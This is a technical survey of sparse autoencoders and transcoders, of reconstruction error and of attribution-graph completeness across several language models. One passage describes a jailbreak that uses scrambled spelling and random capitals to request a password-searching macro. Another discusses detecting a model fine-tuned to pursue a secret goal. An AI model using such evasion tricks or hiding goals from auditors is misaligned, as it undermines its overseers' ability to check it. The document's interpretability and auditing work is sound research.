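Wide SAEs also learn features for combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. With nine features, one per combination, only one is active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine even though they add no information. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the choice would be between 200 features and 10,000.

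To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and its features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Much of the wide dictionary thus consisted of combinations of features like those in a narrow one, though the unexplained 45% could include new content.

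Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible units, and suggest choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries as wide as those for Sonnet.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead suggest a dictionary that switches whole groups of directions on and off, so a concept with several dimensions can use one group without a penalty for each direction. On GPT-2, with 24,576 directions in groups of six, the activations of a single group identified which weekday, month or other member of a family was present 86% of the time. The best ordinary SAE reached 69% with up to six features. But the grouped dictionary lost three to four times as much of the model's predictive performance, so for now it increases the error.

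### Reading a scaling curve

A power law in reconstruction error looks the same whether a dictionary is finding new concepts or tiling old ones. In the allocation model, the exponent is $\alpha$ in the first case and $\beta$ in the second, but we can't tell from a fitted curve, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, which exponent it measures. The error can also fall when the dictionary learns combinations of concepts it already has. When $k$ is fixed, using one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square" frees a slot for another feature.

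Falling error is therefore not evidence that a wider dictionary is finding the missing concepts. To tell whether it is, researchers need to test a list of concepts at every width, as Anthropic did on Sonnet. In circuit tracing, tiling could shrink the error nodes on everyday text while leaving those on rare subjects as large as before.

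## Anthropic's 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku: error nodes in attribution graphs

Lower reconstruction error helps circuit tracing only if it makes attribution graphs more complete. Ameisen and colleagues measured reconstruction error and graph completeness for the same dictionaries on an 18-layer research model, and also trained dictionaries on the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku dictionary had three times as many features as the research model's largest, but left almost twice as much variance unexplained. In one example graph from the research model, 39% of the paths back from the output (weighted by strength) ended in an error node, even with 10 million features.

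### Reconstruction error in the two models

The team trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. These widths are totals over all layers. The largest dictionary for each model compares as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token (L0), all layers | 88 | 235 |
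| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training tokens per feature | about 300 | about 530 |
| Training text | pretraining | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Sparsity penalty as width grew | constant | increased |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

An L0 of 88 across the 18-layer model's 17 MLP layers is an average of only about five active features per layer, though each layer's reconstruction can also use features from earlier layers.

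Wider dictionaries had lower error on both models. The number of active features (L0) stayed about the same on the 18-layer model and fell on Haiku, so the improvement did not come from having more active features. The team also trained wider dictionaries for longer, and they note that the gains reflect both the added width and the longer training.

Features in wider dictionaries were also more specific. Ameisen and colleagues checked which features were active on twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". One feature in the 300,000-feature dictionary was active on six of the twelve prompts, while almost half of the "during" features in the 30-million-feature dictionary were active on only one prompt. Features from wider dictionaries scored better on automated tests of interpretability, but a researcher following one behaviour across several prompts has to group more of them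 by hand.

### What the comparison shows about model size

Haiku's dictionary was wider than the 18-layer model's, had more active features and was trained on more text. These differences normally lower reconstruction error, so they can't explain why Haiku's was higher. With equal settings, Haiku's error would presumably have been more than 1.9 times the 18-layer model's.

The different sparsity penalties probably matter little, because a penalty affects error mainly by changing the number of active features (L0), and Haiku's L0 was higher than the 18-layer model's.

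Depth could matter more, because a deeper model spreads the same number of dictionary features over more layers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many layers Haiku has. The 18-layer model's dictionary had about 590,000 features per layer, so Haiku's dictionary had fewer only if Haiku has more than 51 layers. By the same arithmetic, it had fewer active features per layer only if Haiku has more than 45 layers.

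The data mix is harder to dismiss because the 18-layer model was only pretrained, so its dictionary learned from pretraining text alone, while Haiku's also had to cover fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may also have given Haiku computations that are harder to reconstruct than those of a pretrained model of the same size.

The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct, but it can't show how fast the error grows, because it includes only two models, their sizes are undisclosed, and they differ in more than size. It is mainly useful for extending OpenAI's result for GPT-4 to transcoders. OpenAI's comparison within one model family isolates the effect of size much better, but it covered only one layer of the residual stream, while Anthropic's transcoders covered every MLP layer.

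### Scores from the graphs

The graph scores are for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 260 short passages from the Pile, an open text dataset, excluding its books. They chose passages where the model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes trivial cases.

On average, completeness and replacement scores rose with dictionary width, with "large but diminishing returns". Switching from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to a CLT helped more than any other change in method. The full replacement model has no error nodes to correct it. Its most likely next token also matched the underlying model's more often as width grew, and more often with CLTs than with PLTs. The best match rate was 50%. This test is harsher than the graph scores because errors compound across layers.

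The paper plots the averages, but the exact scores it lists belong to example graphs:

| Dictionary (10 million features, all layers) | Completeness, "telephone" prompt | Replacement, "telephone" prompt | Average path length, capitals prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The path lengths come from a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities. Ameisen and colleagues describe the telephone graphs as representative, but they also say they picked some of their examples for especially high or low scores. The linked graphs are pruned, and it is unclear from the paper whether the scores were calculated before or after pruning. The scores are therefore better for comparing the two kinds of transcoder on one prompt than for estimating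 a typical error share.

In another of the team's graphs, for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", ten of the inputs listed for one basketball feature are error nodes. The feature's strongest input is another basketball feature, with a weight of 0.201. Most of the error nodes have small weights, but the error from the layer-12 MLP on the word "of" has a weight of −0.039, which makes it the second-strongest input suppressing the feature. A researcher can see fairly well why the feature is active, but less well what suppresses it.

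### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The two telephone graphs have almost the same completeness, so an average node loses about a fifth of its input to errors in both. Their replacement scores differ by 0.24, mostly because the PLT graph has longer paths. The average backward walk, calculated from completeness and replacement score, is about 2 steps for the CLT and 2.9 for the PLTs. If the PLT graph had its own loss per node but walks as short as the CLT's, its replacement score would have been about 0.57. Loss per node therefore accounts for only about 0.04 of the gap, and path length for the rest.

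PLT paths are longer partly because models repeat similar features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces this chain with features at layer 1 that write to many later layers.

Such chains likely arise because the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer one. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so older information becomes fainter unless later layers amplify it. A CLT can represent all the rounds of amplification with one feature, whereas PLTs need a separate feature for each round. If a PLT dictionary lacks one of those features, the researcher can't trace the path any further back.

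Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well as PLTs or better with the same training compute, despite having more decoder parameters. When Lindsey and colleagues replicated the method on GPT-2, CLTs generally beat PLTs even with equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically.

Some of the CLT's advantage may come from leaving out steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graph. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model in which a CLT turns a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. A high replacement score means that paths run from the prompt to the output through features, but the underlying model may not use those paths.

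### How much loss each step can afford

A simple approximation, which Ameisen and colleagues don't use, shows how path length limits the acceptable loss. Suppose every path has $n$ steps and each step loses a share $e$ of its input to error nodes. Then

$$R \approx (1 - e)^{n}$$

where $R$ is the replacement score. The telephone scores fit this with $n = 2.2$ for the CLT and $n = 4.0$ for the PLTs. The path lengths measured on the capitals prompt, 2.3 and 3.7, are close to these. Since they come from a different prompt, the agreement is only weak support for the approximation.

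Solving for $e$ gives the largest loss per step that still reaches a given replacement score:

| Target replacement score | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 26% | 17% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 9.2% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

With the CLT's path length, a replacement score of 0.9 would require a loss of about 4.5% per step, compared with about 20% in the telephone graph. PLTs would need a loss of 2.8% per step.

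Deeper models may need still lower losses per step because they have room for longer chains of computation, and prompts that require several steps of reasoning are among the most interesting to trace. A CLT shortens chains that merely repeat a concept, but it shouldn't shorten chains in which each step computes something new. If such a chain has ten steps, each can lose only 1%. These two prompts on one model aren't enough to determine how much path length grows with model size.

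### From reconstruction error to error share

The share of input that comes from error nodes falls more slowly than reconstruction error. Reconstruction error scales with the squared length of the error vector, while the weight of an edge from an error node scales with the length itself. Halving the length of every error vector therefore cuts reconstruction error to a quarter but only roughly halves the error nodes' share.

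The telephone graph allows a rough estimate. If a better dictionary shortened all the error vectors by the same factor and left the features' contributions unchanged, cutting the loss per step from 20% to 4.5% would require errors about a fifth as long. Reconstruction error would then fall from 11.5% to about 0.4%. The fitted curves for GPT-4 with 32 active features and for Gemma 2 with about 60 both level off near 20% reconstruction error, though those are for SAEs on the residual stream.

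This estimate is crude because it combines one graph's completeness with an average error over ordinary text. A better dictionary might also remove the most harmful errors first, in which case a much smaller improvement would be enough.

The relationship also varies between models. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, so their reconstruction error was roughly twice that of the best dictionary for the 18-layer model. Yet they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, both well above those of the telephone graph. Easier prompts may explain part of this, such as 'The opposite of "large" is', which had a replacement score of 0.77. A reconstruction error of 20% can go with quite different error shares, so a conversion based on one model can't safely be applied to another.

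Reconstruction error and replacement score are more closely linked within a single model and transcoder design. In the five-organisation replication, Lindsey and colleagues found a high correlation between them, but changing the design shifted the relationship. For example, a skip connection passes its input on linearly, including errors from earlier layers. All of this counts towards the transcoder's reconstruction, but only the part that came from features counts towards the replacement score.

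Training can also improve the replacement model's output while making its graphs slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that training the whole replacement model together might give error nodes less weight at the same reconstruction error. The replication team tried a version of this on GPT-2 by fine-tuning skip transcoders, without error nodes, to match the original model's predictions as well as its activations. The difference between the two models' predictions (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and reconstruction error barely changed, from 22.6% to 23%. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs need to be measured separately from the output. The team thinks a different balance between the two goals might work better, so this one trial doesn't rule out the approach.

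### A prompt that the dictionary could not read

Averages over ordinary text can hide prompts on which the method fails almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for an office macro that searches for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals to get past the model's safeguards. Haiku refuses, and features related to refusal are active just before its reply. A researcher would want to trace those features back to the words that triggered them, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the trace ends there.

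The team points out that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But Haiku presumably extracted something from the scrambled words that made it refuse, and the dictionary has no features for it. This gap matters for safety research because people who try to trick a model often use unusual text.

Such failures would barely change an average score. If 99 prompts in 100 had a replacement score of 0.61 and the other had 0.05, the average would still be 0.60. A wider dictionary trained on the same kind of text could raise the average by improving on common prompts while still failing on this one.

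Ameisen and colleagues suggest two remedies that might help here. One is to fine-tune the replacement model on the kind of text researchers care about, but this helps only with tricks someone has already thought of. The other is to develop ways of tracing back from error nodes. The graph would still have a gap in the middle that researchers couldn't interpret, but it could at least connect the refusal to particular words in the prompt.

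### What error share is acceptable

Researchers have no agreed threshold for how much of a graph's flow can start at error nodes. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when the proportion is large, but they don't specify how large. The right threshold probably depends on what the graph is for.

Researchers can find a mechanism in an attribution graph even when reconstruction error is large. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-feature dictionary to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which confirms that the Texas step matters, whatever the error nodes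 contain.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lower reconstruction error would raise that share by an unknown amount, because error nodes aren't the only cause of failure. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would leave those patterns unexplained. For example, in a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Haiku shows the answer "Sally" coming from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

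A missing feature is much harder to interpret than one that is present. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word. In the other half, either Haiku didn't plan ahead or the dictionary had no features for the planned words, and the attribution graphs don't show which.

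Ruling out a mechanism requires a far smaller error share than finding one. At a replacement score of 0.61, error nodes account for 39% of the paths, and any of those paths could involve an unknown mechanism. The team also traced a version of Haiku that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a secret goal, and they found the goal in the graphs. If they had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the model had no such goal.

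One way to set a threshold, then, is to require that the share of paths lost to errors be smaller than the smallest influence that would matter. Someone who would worry about a hidden goal with 5% of the influence on an answer would need a replacement score above 0.95. By the approximation above, this allows a loss of about 2% per step on paths of 2.3 steps. Even a score that high would not rule out such a goal, because a mechanism that works by changing attention patterns might not appear in the graph at all.

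A strict threshold would also be hard to use in practice, since researchers discard much of the graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues list the effect of different pruning thresholds on the graph for an acronym prompt. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
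| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to the default of 55 lowers completeness by 17 percentage points, more than the 13 points missing from the larger graph. If a person can only make sense of about 50 nodes, a dictionary with less error may not improve the final explanation by much. But a researcher who suspects that pruning removed something important can restore the nodes and examine them, which is impossible with what is lost to error nodes.

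Pruning can also trade one kind of loss for the other. The five-organisation team found that the best way to get a sparse graph was to train transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted, then prune. The extra features would lower reconstruction error, so more of what the graph leaves out could be recovered.

Both scores also overstate how much people understand, because they count a feature as explained even when nobody has interpreted it correctly. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The replacement score would have been the same with either label. They could correct the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers up to 99, but most features can't be tested on every possible case.

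Any threshold would also have to specify the prompts, because scores rise with conversation length. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that the tokens may account for less of the influence. Until the cause is known, a dictionary that scores 0.9 on a long conversation and 0.8 on a short one may not have captured more in the long one.

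## Open transcoders from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B: error across model sizes

Anthropic's comparison of two models couldn't separate the effect of size from differences in training data and dictionary settings. Open models allow a cleaner test because several groups have published transcoders for whole model families. The best candidate is Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025 with the same dictionary widths for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, Google reports the errors in plots rather than tables, and in the main alternative, a suite for Qwen3, sparsity changes along with model size. The published results therefore don't show how fast transcoder error rises with model size, although anyone can download the weights needed to measure it.

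### The same widths on five models

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for every layer of all five models, with 16,384 or 262,144 features per layer and target L0s of 10 and 100. At four depths in each model, they also trained transcoders with 65,536 features and used target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. The suite also includes SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), the whole project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

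This is close to a controlled experiment on model size. A researcher could run the five models on the same text and compare the errors of their 262,144-feature transcoders at the same relative depth. McDougall and colleagues plot error against L0 for SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model. Wider dictionaries and higher L0s both gave lower error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) plots transcoder error model by model for Gemma 3 and other families. Neither plot comes with the numbers needed for a table of error by model size.

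Shabalin and Piotrowski do list the L0s they measured, which are similar enough across models that the comparison would be fair. Google's model card for *Gemma Scope 2* gives an L0 of 10 to 20 for the "small" setting, but on ordinary web text, the small transcoders with 262,144 features had between 41 and 47 active two-thirds of the way through each model. As a rough guide, OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 implies that going from 41 to 47 active features would change the error by about one percentage point. Dead features wouldn't distort the comparison much either, since between 63% and 74% of the features were active at least once, with no trend by model size.

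A fixed width does mean a relatively smaller dictionary on a larger model, and this affects what the transcoders learn. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP (a cosine similarity above 0.6):

| Gemma 3 model | L0 | Neurons per layer | Dictionary features per neuron | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
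|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 45 | 6,912 | 38 | 5.9% | 58% |
| 4B | 47 | 10,240 | 26 | 8.9% | 64% |
| 12B | 47 | 15,360 | 17 | 15.6% | 74% |
| 27B | 41 | 21,504 | 12 | 37.1% | 83% |

They explain the rise by the growing number of neurons at a constant dictionary width. That can't fully explain it at this depth, because the 27B model has three times as many neurons as the 1B model but more than six times as many neuron features. About half of the live features in the 27B dictionary are near-copies of neurons, compared with about 8% in the 1B dictionary, which leaves fewer features for everything else, as one would expect if a 262,144-feature dictionary were getting too small for the model. But the share of near-copies doesn't measure error, since a good reconstruction may need copies of important neurons.

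### Why the cross-layer transcoders stop at 1B

Google trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the 270M and 1B models, probably because of the compute required. Each CLT feature also writes to later layers, so doubling the number of layers at the same width per layer roughly quadruples the number of decoder vectors and, in a straightforward implementation, the compute. Training also needs activations from every layer at once, so the input data for each step grows in proportion to depth.

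The following table applies this to dictionaries with 262,144 features per layer, counting encoder and decoder weights:

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Parameters, PLTs | Parameters, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 16 billion | 114 billion |
| 4B | 34 | 46 billion | 422 billion |
| 12B | 48 | 97 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 27B | 62 | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion |

The last CLT would have about a hundred times as many parameters as the model it explains. Google's actual CLTs are much smaller, with 262,144 or 524,288 features. These appear to be totals over all layers, since McDougall and colleagues built the CLTs by choosing some features from each layer's dictionary. If the total stayed fixed as models grew, each layer would eventually have too few features. Spread over the 62 layers of the 27B model, 524,288 features would come to about 8,500 per layer, well under half the number of neurons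 in each layer.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute by processing only the decoder vectors of active features, so the effective compute grows roughly in proportion to depth. The number of parameters still grows with the square of depth, so they had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

They also saved training time by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries. Starting with the earliest layers, they picked features for the multi-layer dictionary and skipped any in later layers that resembled one they had already picked. They then trained the combined dictionary while lowering its L0 over 50,000 steps. In a related design, a crosscoder that spans four layers of the residual stream, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to where they started. If the same is true of CLTs, much of a large CLT could be trained one layer at a time, which would reduce training compute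 but not the number of parameters.

### CLT scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B

CLT-Forge, the open library by Draye and colleagues, makes CLTs practical for researchers outside the large companies. Training the million-feature dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs and used 300 million tokens. That is about 290 tokens per feature, close to the roughly 300 Anthropic used for its largest dictionary on the 18-layer model.

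Draye and colleagues give one set of approximate figures for both GPT-2 and Llama: 70% to 80% of the variance explained, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. Without separate figures for each model, we can't tell whether the larger one was harder to reconstruct.

The open CLTs' graph scores look better than the 0.61 and 0.80 in Anthropic's "telephone" example, but there are good reasons not to compare them directly. A replacement score of 0.8 with completeness of 0.95 implies an average backward walk of about four steps, because (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.95) = 4. The telephone graph's average is about two. The open CLTs would therefore have longer paths and lose a quarter as much to error at each step, despite leaving about twice as much variance unexplained. Such a large difference probably comes at least partly from how each group chose its prompts and calculated its scores.

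Easier prompts, different pruning and the number of active features could each explain some of the gap. Draye and colleagues describe their number of active features only as low (on Llama it had fallen below 100 a third of the way through training). A comparison would need to hold all three constant. Because Anthropic hasn't released its dictionaries, the practical way to do this is to train different kinds of dictionary on one open model and score them on the same prompts.

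The activations used for training can also contain errors. Saving Llama's activations for 300 million tokens would take about 20 terabytes, so CLT-Forge can store them as 8-bit integers. Draye and colleagues report that this introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error. If that figure is a share of variance, it is about half of what the CLTs leave unexplained. If it is a ratio of vector lengths, the share of variance is only 1.6%, which hardly matters.

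### Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders for every layer of five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features per layer. It tests whether a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" already represents "accountant" when it chooses between "a" and "an". The 14B model usually chose "an" when it was correct, and its graphs contained accountant features that pushed it towards "an". The smallest models always chose "a". The evidence comes from switching features off or amplifying them and doesn't rely on low reconstruction error.

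These transcoders are poorly suited to measuring the effect of size on error because they differ in sparsity. mwhanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, the collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains low-L0 versions for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 14B models but standard ones for 4B and 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured these L0s:

| Qwen3 model | L0 | Features per dimension of the residual stream |
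|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19 | 80 |
| 4B | 35 | 64 |
| 8B | 44 | 40 |
| 14B | 56 | 32 |

The larger models have relatively narrower dictionaries, which raises the error, but many more active features, which lowers it. For GPT-4 at this width, OpenAI's formula predicts that increasing the number of active features (L0) from 19 to 56 would lower the error from 0.45 to 0.38, although an L0 of 19 is a little below the range of the fit. A flat error curve across the Qwen3 models could therefore hide a substantial increase with size.

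The same mismatch complicates the planning result. Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer seldom had any planning features active, but the 1.7B dictionary also activates only a third as many features per token as the 14B one, so it might miss some planning features that the small model has. The main finding probably still holds, since the small models also failed the task itself, which involves no transcoder. But on sentences about counting animals, the researchers often found features for the planned number when it was 1, less often when it was higher, and they couldn't tell whether Qwen3 lacks these features or the transcoders miss them.

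In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same transcoders to study how models store and retrieve facts about a user. They report that the 0.6B replacement model matches the original model's top prediction 98.7% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues got from a full replacement model on difficult passages. The prompts may have been very predictable, or the replacement model may have included error nodes, which guarantee a match.

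Mao and colleagues' experiments on extracting facts suggest why larger models might be harder to reconstruct at a fixed L0. They switched off the features that appeared most often in the circuit and measured how much more this changed the model's answer than switching off random features did. Switching off 100 features instead of 10 hardly changed the effect on the 4B model (0.70 to 0.72) but increased it on the 8B model (0.22 to 0.36). They conclude that larger models spread this computation over more features. The 8B dictionary also has a higher L0, so some of the spreading could come from the dictionary.

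OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has also published two sets of transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 and 131,000 features per layer. Their L0s are nearly equal, at 52 and 53, so they are useful for testing the effect of width on a single model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents the team's newer tools for Qwen3 1.7B, which add readable units for attention to the usual MLP transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the larger Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

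### Lowering the error without more features

A skip transcoder is an ordinary transcoder plus an affine skip connection, the linear term $W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x}$. This term adds only as many parameters as $d/2$ extra features would, where $d$ is the number of entries in the residual stream. For Gemma 3 27B, that is about 2,700 features, or 1% of a dictionary with 262,144 features.

Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders beat ordinary ones at every width they compared, and Gemma Scope 2 extends the result to CLTs. McDougall and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders and CLTs with and without the skip connection, and the connection lowered the error at a given L0 for both. On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, the versions with skip connections also needed fewer features to account for a given share of the graph's influence. That makes the graph easier to read, but it doesn't show that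 error nodes carry less of the influence. On GPT-2, skip connections didn't improve the replacement score.

Another option is to fine-tune a finished dictionary so that the model still makes the right predictions when it runs on the reconstructions. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their dictionaries, using a method that Adam Karvonen refined in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. The loss combines the squared reconstruction error (MSE) with the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's:

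$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The researcher chooses $\beta$, and training treats $\alpha$ as a constant at each step. Multiplying by $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, so a 1% reduction in KL counts $\beta$ times as much as a 1% reduction in squared error. One value of $\beta$ can then work for layers and widths whose errors differ greatly.

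The method can improve predictions without changing the reconstruction error, because the dictionary learns to make errors that affect the model's predictions less. This would help anyone running the replacement model on its own. The benefit for attribution graphs is less clear, since the fine-tuning trial on GPT-2 brought predictions closer to the original model's but slightly lowered the replacement score. Draye and colleagues also tried training on the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable and noisy.

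### Using the model's own neurons

The only way to remove the error completely is to do without a dictionary. The output of an MLP layer is already a sum over its neurons. In the gated design that Gemma, Qwen and Llama use,

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{down}, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two linear readings of the layer's input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{down}$ is the direction that neuron $i$ writes to. A graph with every neuron as a node has no error nodes and a replacement score of 1. But Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, or 1.3 million per token. With an L0 of about 41 at every layer, transcoders would give some 2,500 features.

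A graph of that size is too large to read, so researchers keep only the most active neurons, which reintroduces error. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that on Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction error of these pruned neurons was above 1, so always outputting the average activation would have given a lower error. When they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was still higher than the transcoders'. Adding a skip connection lowered the error further but did not improve the predictions.

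They take this as evidence that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the test favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions and standard transcoders aren't. In attribution graphs for 30 prompts, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when each layer had 10 to 100 active units, but the TopK transcoders they tested did not. So for circuit tracing, a dictionary's advantage over plain neurons depends on how well it was trained.

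Neurons are also harder to interpret, though less so than researchers used to think. On an automated test, they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder when the test also included weaker activations. Neurons have more trouble with specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the passage that most activated each. The feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. When they traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", they found three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder had features specifically for red.

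Wider transcoders should be better at finding such concepts. To see how many of the added features are dependable, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder directions:

| Width (one layer) | Stable features | Share of activations from stable features |
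|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 14% |

Increasing the dictionary width about 30-fold little more than doubled the number of stable features, and at most widths more than half of them were neuron features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately, so the widest dictionary produced only slightly more stable units than the MLP has.

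This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce error nodes with width alone, because a feature that appears in one training run but not the next is a doubtful part of an explanation. However, if a wide dictionary divides a continuous concept into small pieces, two runs may divide it differently and both represent it accurately. Training was also short, at roughly 490 million tokens, and many of the features that didn't match neurons had hardly moved from their random starting directions, so longer training might make more of them stable.

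Width is an even harder problem for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and every token uses a few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that most open frontier models now have this design. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has about 131,600 neurons per layer, six times as many as Gemma 3 27B. They advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, but consider a factor of four impractical for such models. If the factor is measured relative to the number of neurons, Qwen 3.5 would need about 526,000 features per layer, twice the width of the largest transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. The extra neurons may also be part of the solution. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron responded to the right two-word phrase 20% of the time.

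## Cross-layer transcoders that reconstruct well by a different mechanism

Error nodes show how much of a model's computation a dictionary fails to reconstruct, but not whether the dictionary computes the rest in the same way as the model. Researchers call a replacement model mechanistically faithful if it goes through the same steps as the underlying model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reconstruct every activation perfectly, leaving no error nodes, and still be unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrated this on a model small enough to check by hand.

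### A two-step circuit

The toy model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in its first layer compare the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

A single neuron in the second layer combines the results:

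$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1 and the answer is yes. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but no second-layer feature fired. Eight first-layer features wrote the outputs of both layers. Four of them each represented one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote $i$ directly. An attribution graph built from this CLT would have a perfect replacement score, but it would show one step from the inputs to the answer, while the model takes two. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same model learned the second step, since a PLT's first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

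### Why the shortcut is cheap

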